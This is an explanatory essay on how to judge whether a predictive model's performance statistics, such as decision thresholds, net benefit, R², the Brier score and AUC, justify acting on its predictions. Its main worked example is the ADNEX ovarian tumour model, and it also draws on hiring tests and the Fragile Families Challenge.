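# Which performance statistics justify acting on an AI system's predictions

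## The decision, its errors and the threshold for acting

A predictive AI system uses the facts of a case to estimate the probability that something is true or will happen, for example that a tumour is malignant or that a request to a chatbot is harmful. Doctors, judges, lenders and software companies use these probabilities to make decisions. Before they do, they usually see a statistic offered as evidence of the system's performance, such as a measure of how well it ranks cases or how closely its probabilities match observed frequencies. Somebody then has to judge whether that statistic justifies acting on the system's predictions.

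Anyone deciding whether to act on a system's predictions could also choose a policy that doesn't need the system. A hospital can give every woman with a suspicious ovarian tumour the more extensive operation, or give it to none of them. Medical papers call these default policies treat-all and treat-none. A statistic justifies acting on a system's predictions if a good value implies that acting on them gives better results, on average, than the better of the two defaults. This standard is demanding, and most commonly used statistics measure something else.

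Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish statistical performance, which concerns the quality of the numbers, from decision-analytic performance, which concerns the quality of the choices people make with them. On their account, good statistical results are not enough to conclude that a model is fit to guide surgery. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine-learning models for heart surgery, found that few studies had checked whether a model would improve decisions, so for most published models there is no evidence that using them would help. The review also calls for new models to be compared with the risk score that surgeons already use.

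### One model and 894 women

The International Ovarian Tumour Analysis group built the ADNEX model to estimate, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* lists its nine predictors: three clinical ones (age, the blood level of a protein called CA125, and whether the clinic is a specialist oncology centre) and six from ultrasound, including the tumour's diameter and the proportion of solid tissue in it. The probability can help clinicians at an oncology centre choose between conservative and advanced surgery, and help those elsewhere decide whether to refer a patient. ADNEX is a form of logistic regression, which is not what people now usually mean by AI, but the same tests apply to any system that returns a probability.

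The group fitted the model on 5,909 patients. A later study tested it on 894 other women, all scheduled for surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues reuse that test to illustrate every measure they discuss. The event is malignancy. It was present in 434 of the women, so the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs, was 49%. Acting means advanced surgery. The decision threshold, the predicted probability at or above which one acts, was 10%, a figure that clinical guidance often recommends. Each woman then falls into one of four cells:

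| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Not flagged (under 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of events that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-events that it flags, here 164 of 460, or 36%. Medical papers usually report the complement of this rate, called specificity, which is 64% here. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases in which the event occurs, here 414 of 578, or 72%.

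Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are conditional on the true state of the tumour, which nobody knows when the surgeon has to choose. PPV is conditional on the flag, which the surgeon has, so it is the more practical figure. But it carries over poorly from one group of patients to another. *Mixed-methods evaluation of the implementation of IOTA-ADNEX ultrasound triage* covers women seen in diagnostic clinics in Britain's National Health Service that used the same 10% threshold. Only 15% of them were classed as high-risk, compared with 65% in the surgical test. ADNEX flagged 39 of these 45 high-risk women, and a companion set of ultrasound rules flagged the other six. With three results outstanding, 12 of the 45 had a borderline or malignant tumour, which is 27%, compared with 72% in the surgical test.

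The Brier score does not require a threshold. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. If a woman's predicted probability is 20%, the squared difference is 0.64 if her tumour is malignant and 0.04 if it is benign. Lower scores are better. ADNEX scored 0.133, while predicting the base rate of 49% for every woman would have scored 0.25.

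Whether 20 missed cancers and 164 needless operations is a good result depends on how many needless operations are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer, and none of these figures measures that.

### From costs to a threshold

Take a single patient whose probability of malignancy is p. If her tumour is malignant, advanced surgery brings some benefit compared with the conservative approach; if it is benign, advanced surgery does some harm. The expected benefit of acting is p × benefit and the expected harm is (1 − p) × harm. Acting is the better choice when

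p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm,

which rearranges to

p > harm / (harm + benefit).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, t. The corresponding odds are t / (1 − t) = harm / benefit. A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the benefit of treating one cancer is nine times the harm of one needless operation. A surgeon who adopts that threshold will accept up to nine needless operations for each cancer treated.

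The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends it to cases where the doctor can also order another test. These cases require two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, and treats without testing above the upper one.

The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the two quantities. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that one can usually set the loss from correct decisions to zero and count only errors. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) apply the formula to ADNEX, measuring harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They put this at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one, since some patients do badly even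 when treated, and 5% for a needless operation, because of complications. The benefit of detection is therefore 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, which treats finding one cancer as worth 16 needless operations.

The threshold for acting already takes into account how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. For a patient at 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would drop to 5%, even if the prediction model stayed the same.

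Given a ratio, we can use the ADNEX table to compare strategies. Suppose one missed cancer is as bad as nine needless operations. Acting on the model at 10% misses 20 cancers and leads to 164 needless operations, so its total harm is equivalent to 20 × 9 + 164 = 344 needless operations. Advanced surgery for everyone misses no cancers but leads to 460 needless operations. Advanced surgery for nobody misses 434 cancers, which is equivalent to 434 × 9 = 3,906 needless operations. Acting on the model does the least harm, though its advantage over advanced surgery for everyone is much smaller than a sensitivity of 95% might suggest.

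Now let a missed cancer cost 16 needless operations, as on Wynants and colleagues' figures, and leave the cut-off at 10%. The model's cost rises to 484 while the cost of operating on everyone stays at 460. The sensitivity, false-positive rate, PPV and Brier score have not moved, and the hospital would do better to ignore the flags. The remedy is to move the cut-off to the 6% that the new ratio implies. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX beat both defaults at every threshold from 5% to 40% when the threshold and the cost ratio matched. (The match also presupposes that a predicted 10% really means 10%, which is a matter of calibration.)

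### Asking people for the number

Few doctors have a threshold in mind, but most can arrive at one through questioning. Vickers and colleagues describe how to do this for prostate biopsy. Doctor and patient would agree to leave the biopsy out at a 1% risk of high-grade cancer and to do it at 99%. The questioner then tries 2% and 98%, and so on inward, until the doctor is no longer sure. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests a simpler method, which is to ask for the largest number of patients the doctor would send for biopsy to find one cancer. An answer of ten gives a threshold of 10%.

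Here the questioner uses the formula in reverse, to infer the relative weight of the two errors from the threshold. *Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, assumes that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment shows how the patient weighs these errors.

People weigh these errors differently, often for good reason. In Vickers and colleagues' examples, a man with school-age children wants any dangerous cancer found while it is curable, and will accept a biopsy at low risk. A doctor who doubts the value of early detection in an older man will require a higher risk before recommending one. Because of such differences, clinicians gave Van Calster and colleagues a range of thresholds for ADNEX. Discussions with doctors from several countries produced a lower bound of 5%, below which the probability would always be too low to recommend advanced surgery,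 and an upper bound of 40%, above which it would always be too high for a conservative approach. At 5% a doctor accepts 19 needless operations per cancer treated, and at 40% only three for every two. The relative weight of a missed cancer therefore varies almost thirteenfold across the range, and recruiting more patients into the validation study would do little to narrow it.

The threshold people give also depends on how they are asked. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, had groups of postgraduate students, most of them physicians, list every harm of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, discuss the list, and divide 100 points among the harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of needless action. For starting treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups settled at a little over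 50%, but when students decided on written patient cases, their choices implied a threshold of about 36%. For switching patients to second-line HIV drugs, one group arrived at 24% and another at 42% after a second round of weighing. These were classroom exercises with 95 participants in all, and the researchers say that no method is a gold standard. Still, the gap of about 14 points between the two methods for tuberculosis is a reason to distrust any single threshold and to check whether the conclusion about a model holds across a range of thresholds.

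Acting on a model's predictions requires a threshold. As Vickers and colleagues remark, if a model gives a man a 40% risk and nobody can say whether that is high or low, nobody can use the model to decide anything.

### Thresholds taken from the data

A popular way to avoid these conversations is to have a computer find the threshold that maximises some statistic, usually the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, a study of eye disease in people with diabetes, chooses its threshold this way and introduces the practice with the words "as is usual". It had just plotted net benefit, a measure designed to make the consequences of errors explicit, but did not use it to choose the threshold.

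The index has a built-in weighting of the two errors. Each extra true positive raises sensitivity by one over the number of events, and each extra false positive lowers specificity by one over the number of non-events. Maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity therefore gives one missed event the same weight as (non-events / events) false alarms. With that ratio in the threshold formula, t equals the base rate. Of the 894 women, 460 had benign tumours and 434 had malignant ones, so a missed cancer would count for 1.06 needless operations. In a clinic where one tumour in twenty is malignant, it would count for 19, even though the disease, the operation and presumably the patients' wishes are the same.

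Wynants and colleagues report classification results for ADNEX at several thresholds, in a different set of patients with a base rate of 41%. The last two columns below show their rates as errors per 1,000 women.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV | Cancers missed | Needless operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (from estimated costs) | 98% | 39% | 64% | 8 | 230 |
| 10% | 97% | 30% | 69% | 12 | 177 |
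| 20% | 93% | 20% | 76% | 29 | 118 |
| 31% (fewest errors in total) | 88% | 15% | 80% | 49 | 89 |
| 41% (the base rate) | 83% | 12% | 83% | 70 | 71 |
| 50% | 76% | 10% | 85% | 98 | 59 |

Moving the threshold from 10% to the base rate spares about 106 women a needless operation but misses about 58 more cancers, so fewer than two operations are avoided for each additional cancer missed. Some patients might accept that trade-off, but no one asked them. The table also shows that sensitivity changes with the threshold, so it makes no sense to state a model's sensitivity without naming the threshold.

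The 31% row comes from minimising the total number of errors, which treats both kinds as equally bad. With a perfectly calibrated model and unlimited data, this method would give a threshold of 50%. The 31% result suggests how much such thresholds depend on the quirks of a data set, and a second sample could well give a different figure.

Accuracy, the share of classifications that are correct, also weights both kinds of error equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues express this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) using regret, which measures how much worse a model's decisions are, on average, than perfect ones. When the two errors are equally bad, accuracy is 1 minus twice the regret. In criminal sentencing, this means treating a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from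 three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the algorithmic-fairness conference FAccT, with a share above 50%.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we should be more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, since they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. A model that returns a probability and lets the user set the threshold divides the work in this way. But Rudner had already replied that settling on a probability means accepting a claim about the strength of the evidence.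 His reply has some force here, because someone must still decide when a validation study is large enough, and its patients similar enough to the local ones, to trust. A mistake in that decision does more harm in cancer surgery than in film recommendations.

### When the number of places is fixed

The threshold formula assumes that decisions are independent, so that operating on one woman doesn't prevent an operation on another. Flores and colleagues contrast such decisions with those that have a fixed quota. An intensive care unit with K free beds admits the K patients with the highest scores, so the effective cut-off is the lowest score among them and changes with each day's arrivals. If the surgeons in the ADNEX study had been able to perform only 400 advanced operations, 178 of the 578 women flagged at the 10% threshold would have gone without one, however carefully that threshold had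 been chosen.

When a quota provides K places and all are filled, true and false positives add up to K. The better model is therefore the one that puts more events among those K, whatever the relative harms of false positives and missed events, and only the order of the scores near the cut-off matters. Those harms still affect whether every place should be filled. Giving a bed to a patient whose risk is below the decision threshold does more harm than good on average, even if the bed would otherwise be empty.

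In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) work through a hypothetical admission model for a unit with three beds and show that the bed limit reduces the benefit the model can deliver. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers part of the loss, but with a higher penalty for each false positive. Many real cases fall between the two kinds. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, a needless referral delays someone who needs the place, and one can treat that delay as extra harm from a false positive, which raises the threshold.

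### Four families of statistic

Van Calster and colleagues sort 32 performance measures into five domains, an arrangement that *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of their work, retains. Sensitivity, PPV and accuracy belong to classification, the domain of the two-by-two table. The other four correspond to the statistics that most often vouch for a system:

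- Variance explained, like the Brier score, measures how close the predictions come to the outcomes overall.
- AUC measures how often a case with the event gets a higher score than a case without it.
- Calibration measures compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, for example whether about 20% of the cases with a 20% prediction turn out to be events.
- Net benefit sets true positives against false positives at a stated decision threshold, so that one can compare a model with the default policies.

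## Reading a variance-explained figure

Variance explained, written R², compares a model's errors with the errors of someone who guesses the average every time. Take the difference between each prediction and its outcome, square it, and add up the squares. Then do the same for the constant guess. R² is

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of guessing the average).

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, guessing the mean every time gives 0, and there is no lower limit. Suppose three patients stay in hospital for 1, 2 and 3 days. Guessing 2 days for each gives squared errors totalling 2. A model that predicts 3, 4 and 5 days is wrong by two days each time, so its squared errors total 12 and its R² is 1 − 12/2 = −5.

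Many people compute R² by squaring the correlation between predictions and outcomes. For these three patients that gives a perfect 1, because correlation ignores a constant bias and any stretching of the scale. The two calculations agree for a linear model fitted by least squares and scored on the data used to fit it, but on new data they can differ as widely as they do here. The squared correlation may be good enough for a hospital that fills a fixed number of places from the top of a ranked list, since adding two days to every prediction leaves the list unchanged, but not for anyone who compares each prediction with a threshold.

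R² is evidence of predictive ability only when it is calculated on cases that weren't used to fit the model. Adding a predictor to a least-squares model never lowers R² on the data used for fitting, even if the predictor is random noise. The result can also depend heavily on how different the test cases are from the training cases. *Limited structural reliability in public educational prediction benchmarks* (2026) reports that, on one data set of school pupils, a model had an R² of 0.24 when the test pupils were a random sample. When the test pupils all came from a school missing from the training data, R² was −0.10, which is worse than guessing the average.

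### The same errors, a different R²

The denominator of R² depends on how much the outcome varies among the people tested. The statistician Cosma Shalizi shows what follows from this in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012). Let the outcome be a + bX plus random noise with variance s, let X have variance v, and suppose we know a and b exactly. The predictions then have variance b²v and the outcomes have variance b²v + s, so

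R² = b²v / (b²v + s).

R² falls towards 0 as v shrinks and rises towards 1 as v grows, but the noise stays the same, so the predictions are as close to the outcomes as before. Clay Ford simulated this in *Is R-squared Useless?* (University of Virginia Library, 2015). R² was 0.94 when the predictor ranged from 1 to 10 and 0.15 when it ranged from 1 to 2, but the average squared error was 0.65 both times.

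A model that predicts the length of hospital stays will therefore have a high variance-explained figure on a test set that runs from day surgery to organ transplants and a low one on a ward that only replaces hips, even if it is wrong by the same number of days in both. A long span of dates raises the figure for trend lines in the same way, including those fitted to AI capability. A high value also doesn't show that the model has the right shape. Ford fitted a straight line to data that followed a steep curve and got 0.85.

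Some methodologists have wanted to drop the statistic. *The R-Squared* (1991) recounts the attacks on it in political science, where Christopher Achen proposed reporting the standard error of the regression instead, which is the typical size of an error in the outcome's own units. Shalizi also prefers an error in real units, or a loss function that reflects the actual consequences of errors. In his example, a smooth curve fitted to daily deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000 has an R² of about a third and a typical error of 12 deaths a day. Someone planning hospital or mortuary capacity can use the typical error. A reader given the R² may conclude that the date "explains" a third of the variation in deaths, which Shalizi calls absurd.

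### Yes/no outcomes

When the outcome is coded 1 or 0, the average squared error is the Brier score, and guessing the average means predicting the base rate for everyone. The quantity that matches R² is the scaled Brier score:

1 − Brier score / (base rate × (1 − base rate)).

For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, this is 1 − 0.133/0.25, or about 0.47.

A model can't reach values near 1 for most yes/no outcomes, because even someone who knew every true risk would not know which events will happen. For example, a model might get every risk right for 1,000 families, half with a 2% risk of eviction and half with a 10% risk. The base rate is 6%, and the model's scaled Brier score is only 0.03. If a city can offer help, and a missed eviction is as bad as 19 needless offers, the decision threshold is 5%. Helping the higher-risk half misses 10 evictions and makes 450 needless offers, so the total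 harm, measured in needless offers, is 10 × 19 + 450 = 640. The harm is 940 if the city helps everyone and 1,140 if it helps no one, so acting on the model is clearly better than either default policy, even though the model explains only 3% of the variance.

A model can also have a substantial R² without changing any decision. Suppose half the cases have a 30% risk and half have a 90% risk. A model that predicts each case's risk correctly has an R² of 0.375, but if the decision threshold is 10%, every case is above it and would be treated the same way without the model. R² doesn't account for the threshold, so when a decision depends on one, no value of R² can justify acting on the predictions or rule it out.

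### One person, or the top of a list

Suppose the outcome is a quantity, such as an exam score, and the user wants to know how one pupil will do. Piaget-Rossel and Rousson (2024), in *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction*, compare the range that would contain the pupil's score 95% of the time with and without the model. Without it, the width of the range is proportional to the standard deviation of all scores. With it, the width is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, which is smaller by a factor of √(1 − R²). The range therefore narrows by

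1 − √(1 − R²).

If scores have a standard deviation of 10, the range without a model is the average plus or minus 19.6 points. A model with an R² of 0.25 narrows the range by 13%, to the prediction plus or minus 17.0 points. Halving the range requires an R² of 0.75. The formula assumes a linear relationship and normally distributed errors with the same spread for everyone. Truman Kelley named the factor √(1 − R²) the coefficient of alienation in 1919, and Clark Hull called 1 minus this factor the percentage of forecasting efficiency in 1928.

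Employers who used aptitude tests found such numbers discouraging, because their tests usually had correlations with job performance of between 0.2 and 0.5, which gave "efficiencies" of 2% to 13%. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell, who worked for the manufacturer Western Electric, thought this pessimism was unwarranted. An employer needs to know only that the people it hires will be better than those it would have hired without the test, not how well each applicant will perform. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, published tables of the share of hires who will prove satisfactory. They assumed that test scores and job performance follow a joint normal distribution, and that performance above some level counts as satisfactory. The table below gives their figures for a correlation of 0.5, which is an R² of 0.25.

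| Satisfactory without the test | Hire the best 5% | Best 10% | Best 20% | Best 30% | Best 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 84% | 78% | 74% | 67% |
| 20% | 59% | 52% | 44% | 38% | 31% |
| 5% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 12% | 9% |

In the top row, half of all applicants would be satisfactory, and the employer hires the 30% with the highest test scores. Of those hires, 74% will be satisfactory. A worthless test would give 50% and a perfect one 100%, so this test achieves about half of the possible improvement. The same correlation narrows an individual prediction by 13%.

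The figure of one half is no accident. Suppose a programme has places for a fraction α of a population. Each person would get some benefit from a place, and across the population these benefits have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. A model predicts each person's benefit, and the places go to those with the highest predictions. The gain over handing out places by lottery follows in four steps:

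1. If the predictions are the best possible ones from the available facts, their variance is R² times the variance of the benefits, so their standard deviation is √R² · σ.
2. If they are also normally distributed, the top fraction α lies above μ + z · √R² · σ, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α.
3. A standard normal variable averages φ(z)/α when it is above z, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The chosen people therefore have an average benefit of μ + √R² · σ · φ(z)/α.
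4. Multiplying by α gives the benefit per member of the population. A lottery would yield αμ. Subtracting this leaves

gain = √R² · σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)).

A model achieves √R² times the gain from perfect prediction, however many places there are. With an R² of 0.25, it achieves half the gain. If there are places for 10% of the population, the people chosen will have an average benefit 0.88 standard deviations above the population average, compared with 1.75 under perfect prediction.

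*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) proves this formula for a linear model with normally distributed benefits, a positive average benefit and places for less than half the population. Hubert Brogden, a psychologist in the US Army's personnel research section, had found the square-root rule in 1946. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) restates the rule without assuming normality, but requires that the outcome have a linear relationship to the predictor and that the two have distributions of the same shape. Brogden also explained how to avoid these assumptions by dividing the improvement from the model's choices by the improvement from the best possible choices. In his worked example, the average score is 4.00 for all 51 people, 4.91 for the 12 chosen and 6.02 for the 12 best, so the choice achieved 0.91/2.02, or 45%, of the possible improvement.

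| R² | Narrowing of the range for one person | Share of the gain from perfect selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.5% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 87% |

The last column is too optimistic for many real programmes because it assumes that benefit grows steadily with the predicted quantity. In Taylor and Russell's bottom row, only 5% of applicants are satisfactory, and the benefit depends on whether a hire is one of them. Hiring the 5% with the highest scores on a test with the same R² of 0.25 raises the satisfactory share of hires from 5% to 24%. Perfect selection would raise it to 100%, so the test provides a fifth of the possible improvement.

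A more serious problem is that the formula requires the R² for the benefit, and few models predict benefits. Many American schools, for example, use software that predicts which pupils will drop out. The pupils most likely to drop out are not necessarily those whom tutoring would help most, so an R² for dropping out cannot go into the formula. An R² for the benefit of tutoring is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without a tutor.

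### Better predictions or more places

An agency could spend money on improving its model or on more places. Perdomo compares the two with a prediction-access ratio, which is the extra benefit from a small increase in α, the share of the population with places, divided by the extra benefit from an equally small increase in √R². When places are scarce and the average benefit is small compared with its spread, the ratio is roughly √R²/α. If R² is 0.25 and there are places for 2% of the population, raising that share to 3% adds about twenty times as much benefit as raising √R² from 0.50 to 0.51. Perdomo concludes that when a model explains even a small part of the variance and places are very scarce, more places usually help far more than better predictions.

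But going from 2% to 3% enlarges the programme by half, while the model improves only slightly. The two options are much closer in proportional terms. With the same starting values, 10% more places raises the gain from targeting by about 8%, and a 10% increase in √R² raises it by 10%. (More places also bring the average benefit to more people, which better predictions do not.) The ratio is therefore little help in choosing between the options until someone prices both, as Perdomo says. The result also applies only to goods that help most potential recipients. It doesn't cover something like advanced surgery, where a model is valuable partly because it spares people a harmful intervention.

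Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask the same question about a different goal: reaching as many as possible of the people in greatest need. They call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because small improvements help most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variance. When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, an agency gains at least as much from a small increase in screening capacity as from an equal increase in R². This result assumes that the agency can screen no more people than there are in need, and that those in need make up between 3% and 50% of the population.

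In records of 274,515 German jobseekers, a model predicted the length of unemployment with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of the unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Screening the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells reached 56% of these long-term cases, compared with 25% for a random choice. To reach 75%, an employment agency would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reached only 1% to 8% fewer of the long-term cases than the full model. These figures leave out any harm from screening people who don't need help. Leaving it out is reasonable if screening leads to an interview with a job adviser, but not if it leads to a sanction.

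### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known case of low variance explained is a contest that sociologists at Princeton ran in 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also had the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

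*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades, and at most 0.06 for the child's perseverance, eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's job training. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

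The organisers concluded that governments using predictive models in criminal justice or child protection should be concerned, and advised them to check whether the achievable accuracy suits the use and whether a complex model beats a simple one by enough to justify using it. They also cautioned that the contest covered only six outcomes, one survey and one group of people. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families from the study to learn why such outcomes are hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024).

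*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding to far more outcomes. The researchers used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with thousands of models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes it was zero or less. The median advantage over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. The child's height was one of the few outcomes with a high R², at 0.62, but sex and height at age nine were enough to match that. The researchers used standard methods and half of the sample, and they say that newer methods or larger data sets might do better.

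These results are strong evidence that nobody can forecast an individual child's life from such data. An R² of 0.2 narrows the range of likely grades for one child by about 11%. The results are weaker evidence against using predictions to decide who gets help first. By the square-root rule, an R² of 0.2 would deliver 45% of the gain from perfect selection if the children with the lowest predicted grades were also those who would benefit most, which the contest did not test. For the yes/no outcomes, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² values are hard to compare because the base rates differ (21% for layoff, 23% for job training and 6% for eviction). At a base rate of 6%, as in the example of the 1,000 families, predictions with an R² of 0.03 can be well worth acting on. Whether the contest's eviction predictions were worth acting on depends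 on how harmful each of the two errors is, which R² does not measure.

### What to ask for alongside R²

By itself, an R² above zero on new cases shows only that, in the population tested, the predictions had smaller squared errors than guessing the average. To decide whether to act on the predictions, a user also needs the typical error in real units, a description of the population, and, if places are limited, the fraction of people who will get one. For selection, the user also needs to know how much the benefit varies.

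Suppose a school has tutors for a tenth of its pupils, tutoring raises exam scores by 5 points on average, and a model predicts each pupil's improvement from tutoring with an R² of 0.25. If improvements have a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing pupils with the model adds an average of 1.8 points per tutored pupil compared with a lottery. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the model adds 8.8 points, or 4.0 if the school has tutors for half of its pupils. If tutoring helps every pupil and the school has tutors for all of them, the model adds nothing, whatever its R².

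## Reading an AUC

AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases. If every case with the event is paired with every case without it, AUC is the share of pairs in which the event case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5. In the ADNEX test, the 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours form 199,640 pairs. The AUC was 0.91, so the woman with cancer had the higher predicted probability in about 182,000 of them.

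### Seven patients by hand

Suppose a model scores seven patients. The three who have the event score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four who don't score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has the event with each who doesn't gives 12 pairs. The event patient at 0.9 outranks all four patients without the event, the one at 0.6 outranks three and the one at 0.3 outranks two, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75.

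AUC stands for "area under the curve", meaning the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. According to *AUC* (Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real, 2008), the ROC curve dates from the Second World War, when it was used to assess radar receivers. It plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold for flagging a patient falls. The threshold starts so high that the model flags nobody, then drops past one patient at a time.

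| Threshold | Patient newly flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | event | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | non-event | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | event | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | non-event | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.3 | event | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.2 | non-event | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | non-event | 1 | 1 |

The curve goes up at each event and right at each non-event. Each step right adds a strip that is a quarter wide and as high as the share of events ranked above that non-event. The area is therefore (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, the same as from counting pairs.

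### What the order leaves out

Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the AUC the same. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUC is still 0.91, but a woman's 95% probability becomes 0.95%, and nobody reaches the 10% threshold. If doctors acted on the model, nobody would get advanced surgery, and the total harm worked out earlier would rise from the equivalent of 344 needless operations to 3,906. The Brier score would get worse, rising from 0.133 to about 0.48.

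A model can also have exactly the right probabilities and a low AUC. Lobo and his co-authors, ecologists who study models of where species live, give an example in which the probability of finding a species is 40% in one half of a territory and 60% in the other. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an AUC of 0.60. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%, and acting only in the 60% half leads to 400 errors per 1,000 sites, compared with 500 for acting everywhere or nowhere.

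An AUC doesn't specify a threshold, and published ROC curves usually don't either. *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1* (Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 86 studies that tested a medical model on new patients. Of these, 52 printed a ROC curve without thresholds, and only one marked several. The paper's example is a model for men who have had chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It estimates the probability that their lymph nodes still contain tumour and should be removed. The AUC was 0.77 in 550 new patients. At a threshold of 20%, which earlier work had suggested as reasonable, sensitivity was 99% and specificity 7%. Operating only on men above that threshold would spare about 13 of the 180 men without tumour an operation and miss about 4 of the 370 with it. A 20% threshold implies that one missed tumour is as bad as four needless operations, so using the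 model is about as good as operating on everyone.

AUC also has no term for how bad each error is, though the statistician David Hand argues that it implies a weighting of the errors that varies from model to model, which matters mainly when choosing between models. AUC doesn't include the base rate either. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a PPV of 72% in a group where half the tumours were malignant. In a clinic where 5% of tumours are malignant, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give a PPV of 12%, although the AUC could still be 0.91.

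### Easy negatives and pooled groups

AUC depends heavily on which non-events are in the test, though not on how many there are. Suppose ADNEX could also score healthy women, whom no surgeon would consider operating on, and ranked them all below every cancer patient. Adding 460 of them to the test would raise the AUC from 0.91 to about 0.96, and adding 4,140 would raise it to 0.99, but the model would be no better at telling malignant tumours from benign ones.

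Lobo and colleagues consider this the most serious drawback of AUC in ecology. Ecologists rarely have data confirming where a species is absent, so they often invent absences in places unlike those where it lives. The more these places differ from the species' habitat, the higher the AUC, even for a bad model. Enlarging the map has a similar effect. If a species lives at 10 of 100 sites and a model predicts it at 20, including all 10, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 89%, although the species is absent from half of the sites where the model predicts it.

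*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) tested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. In the first test, the non-events were real microRNA sequences with their letters shuffled, and one program, MiRFinder, had an AUC of 0.992. In the second, the non-events were plausible candidates from a worm's genome, and MiRFinder's AUC was 0.772. Another program, RNAmicro, ranked last in the first test and first in the second. The events also differed between the tests, so the change in non-events may not account for the whole drop. Still, a biologist looking for new genes has to sort real candidates, so the second test is the relevant one.

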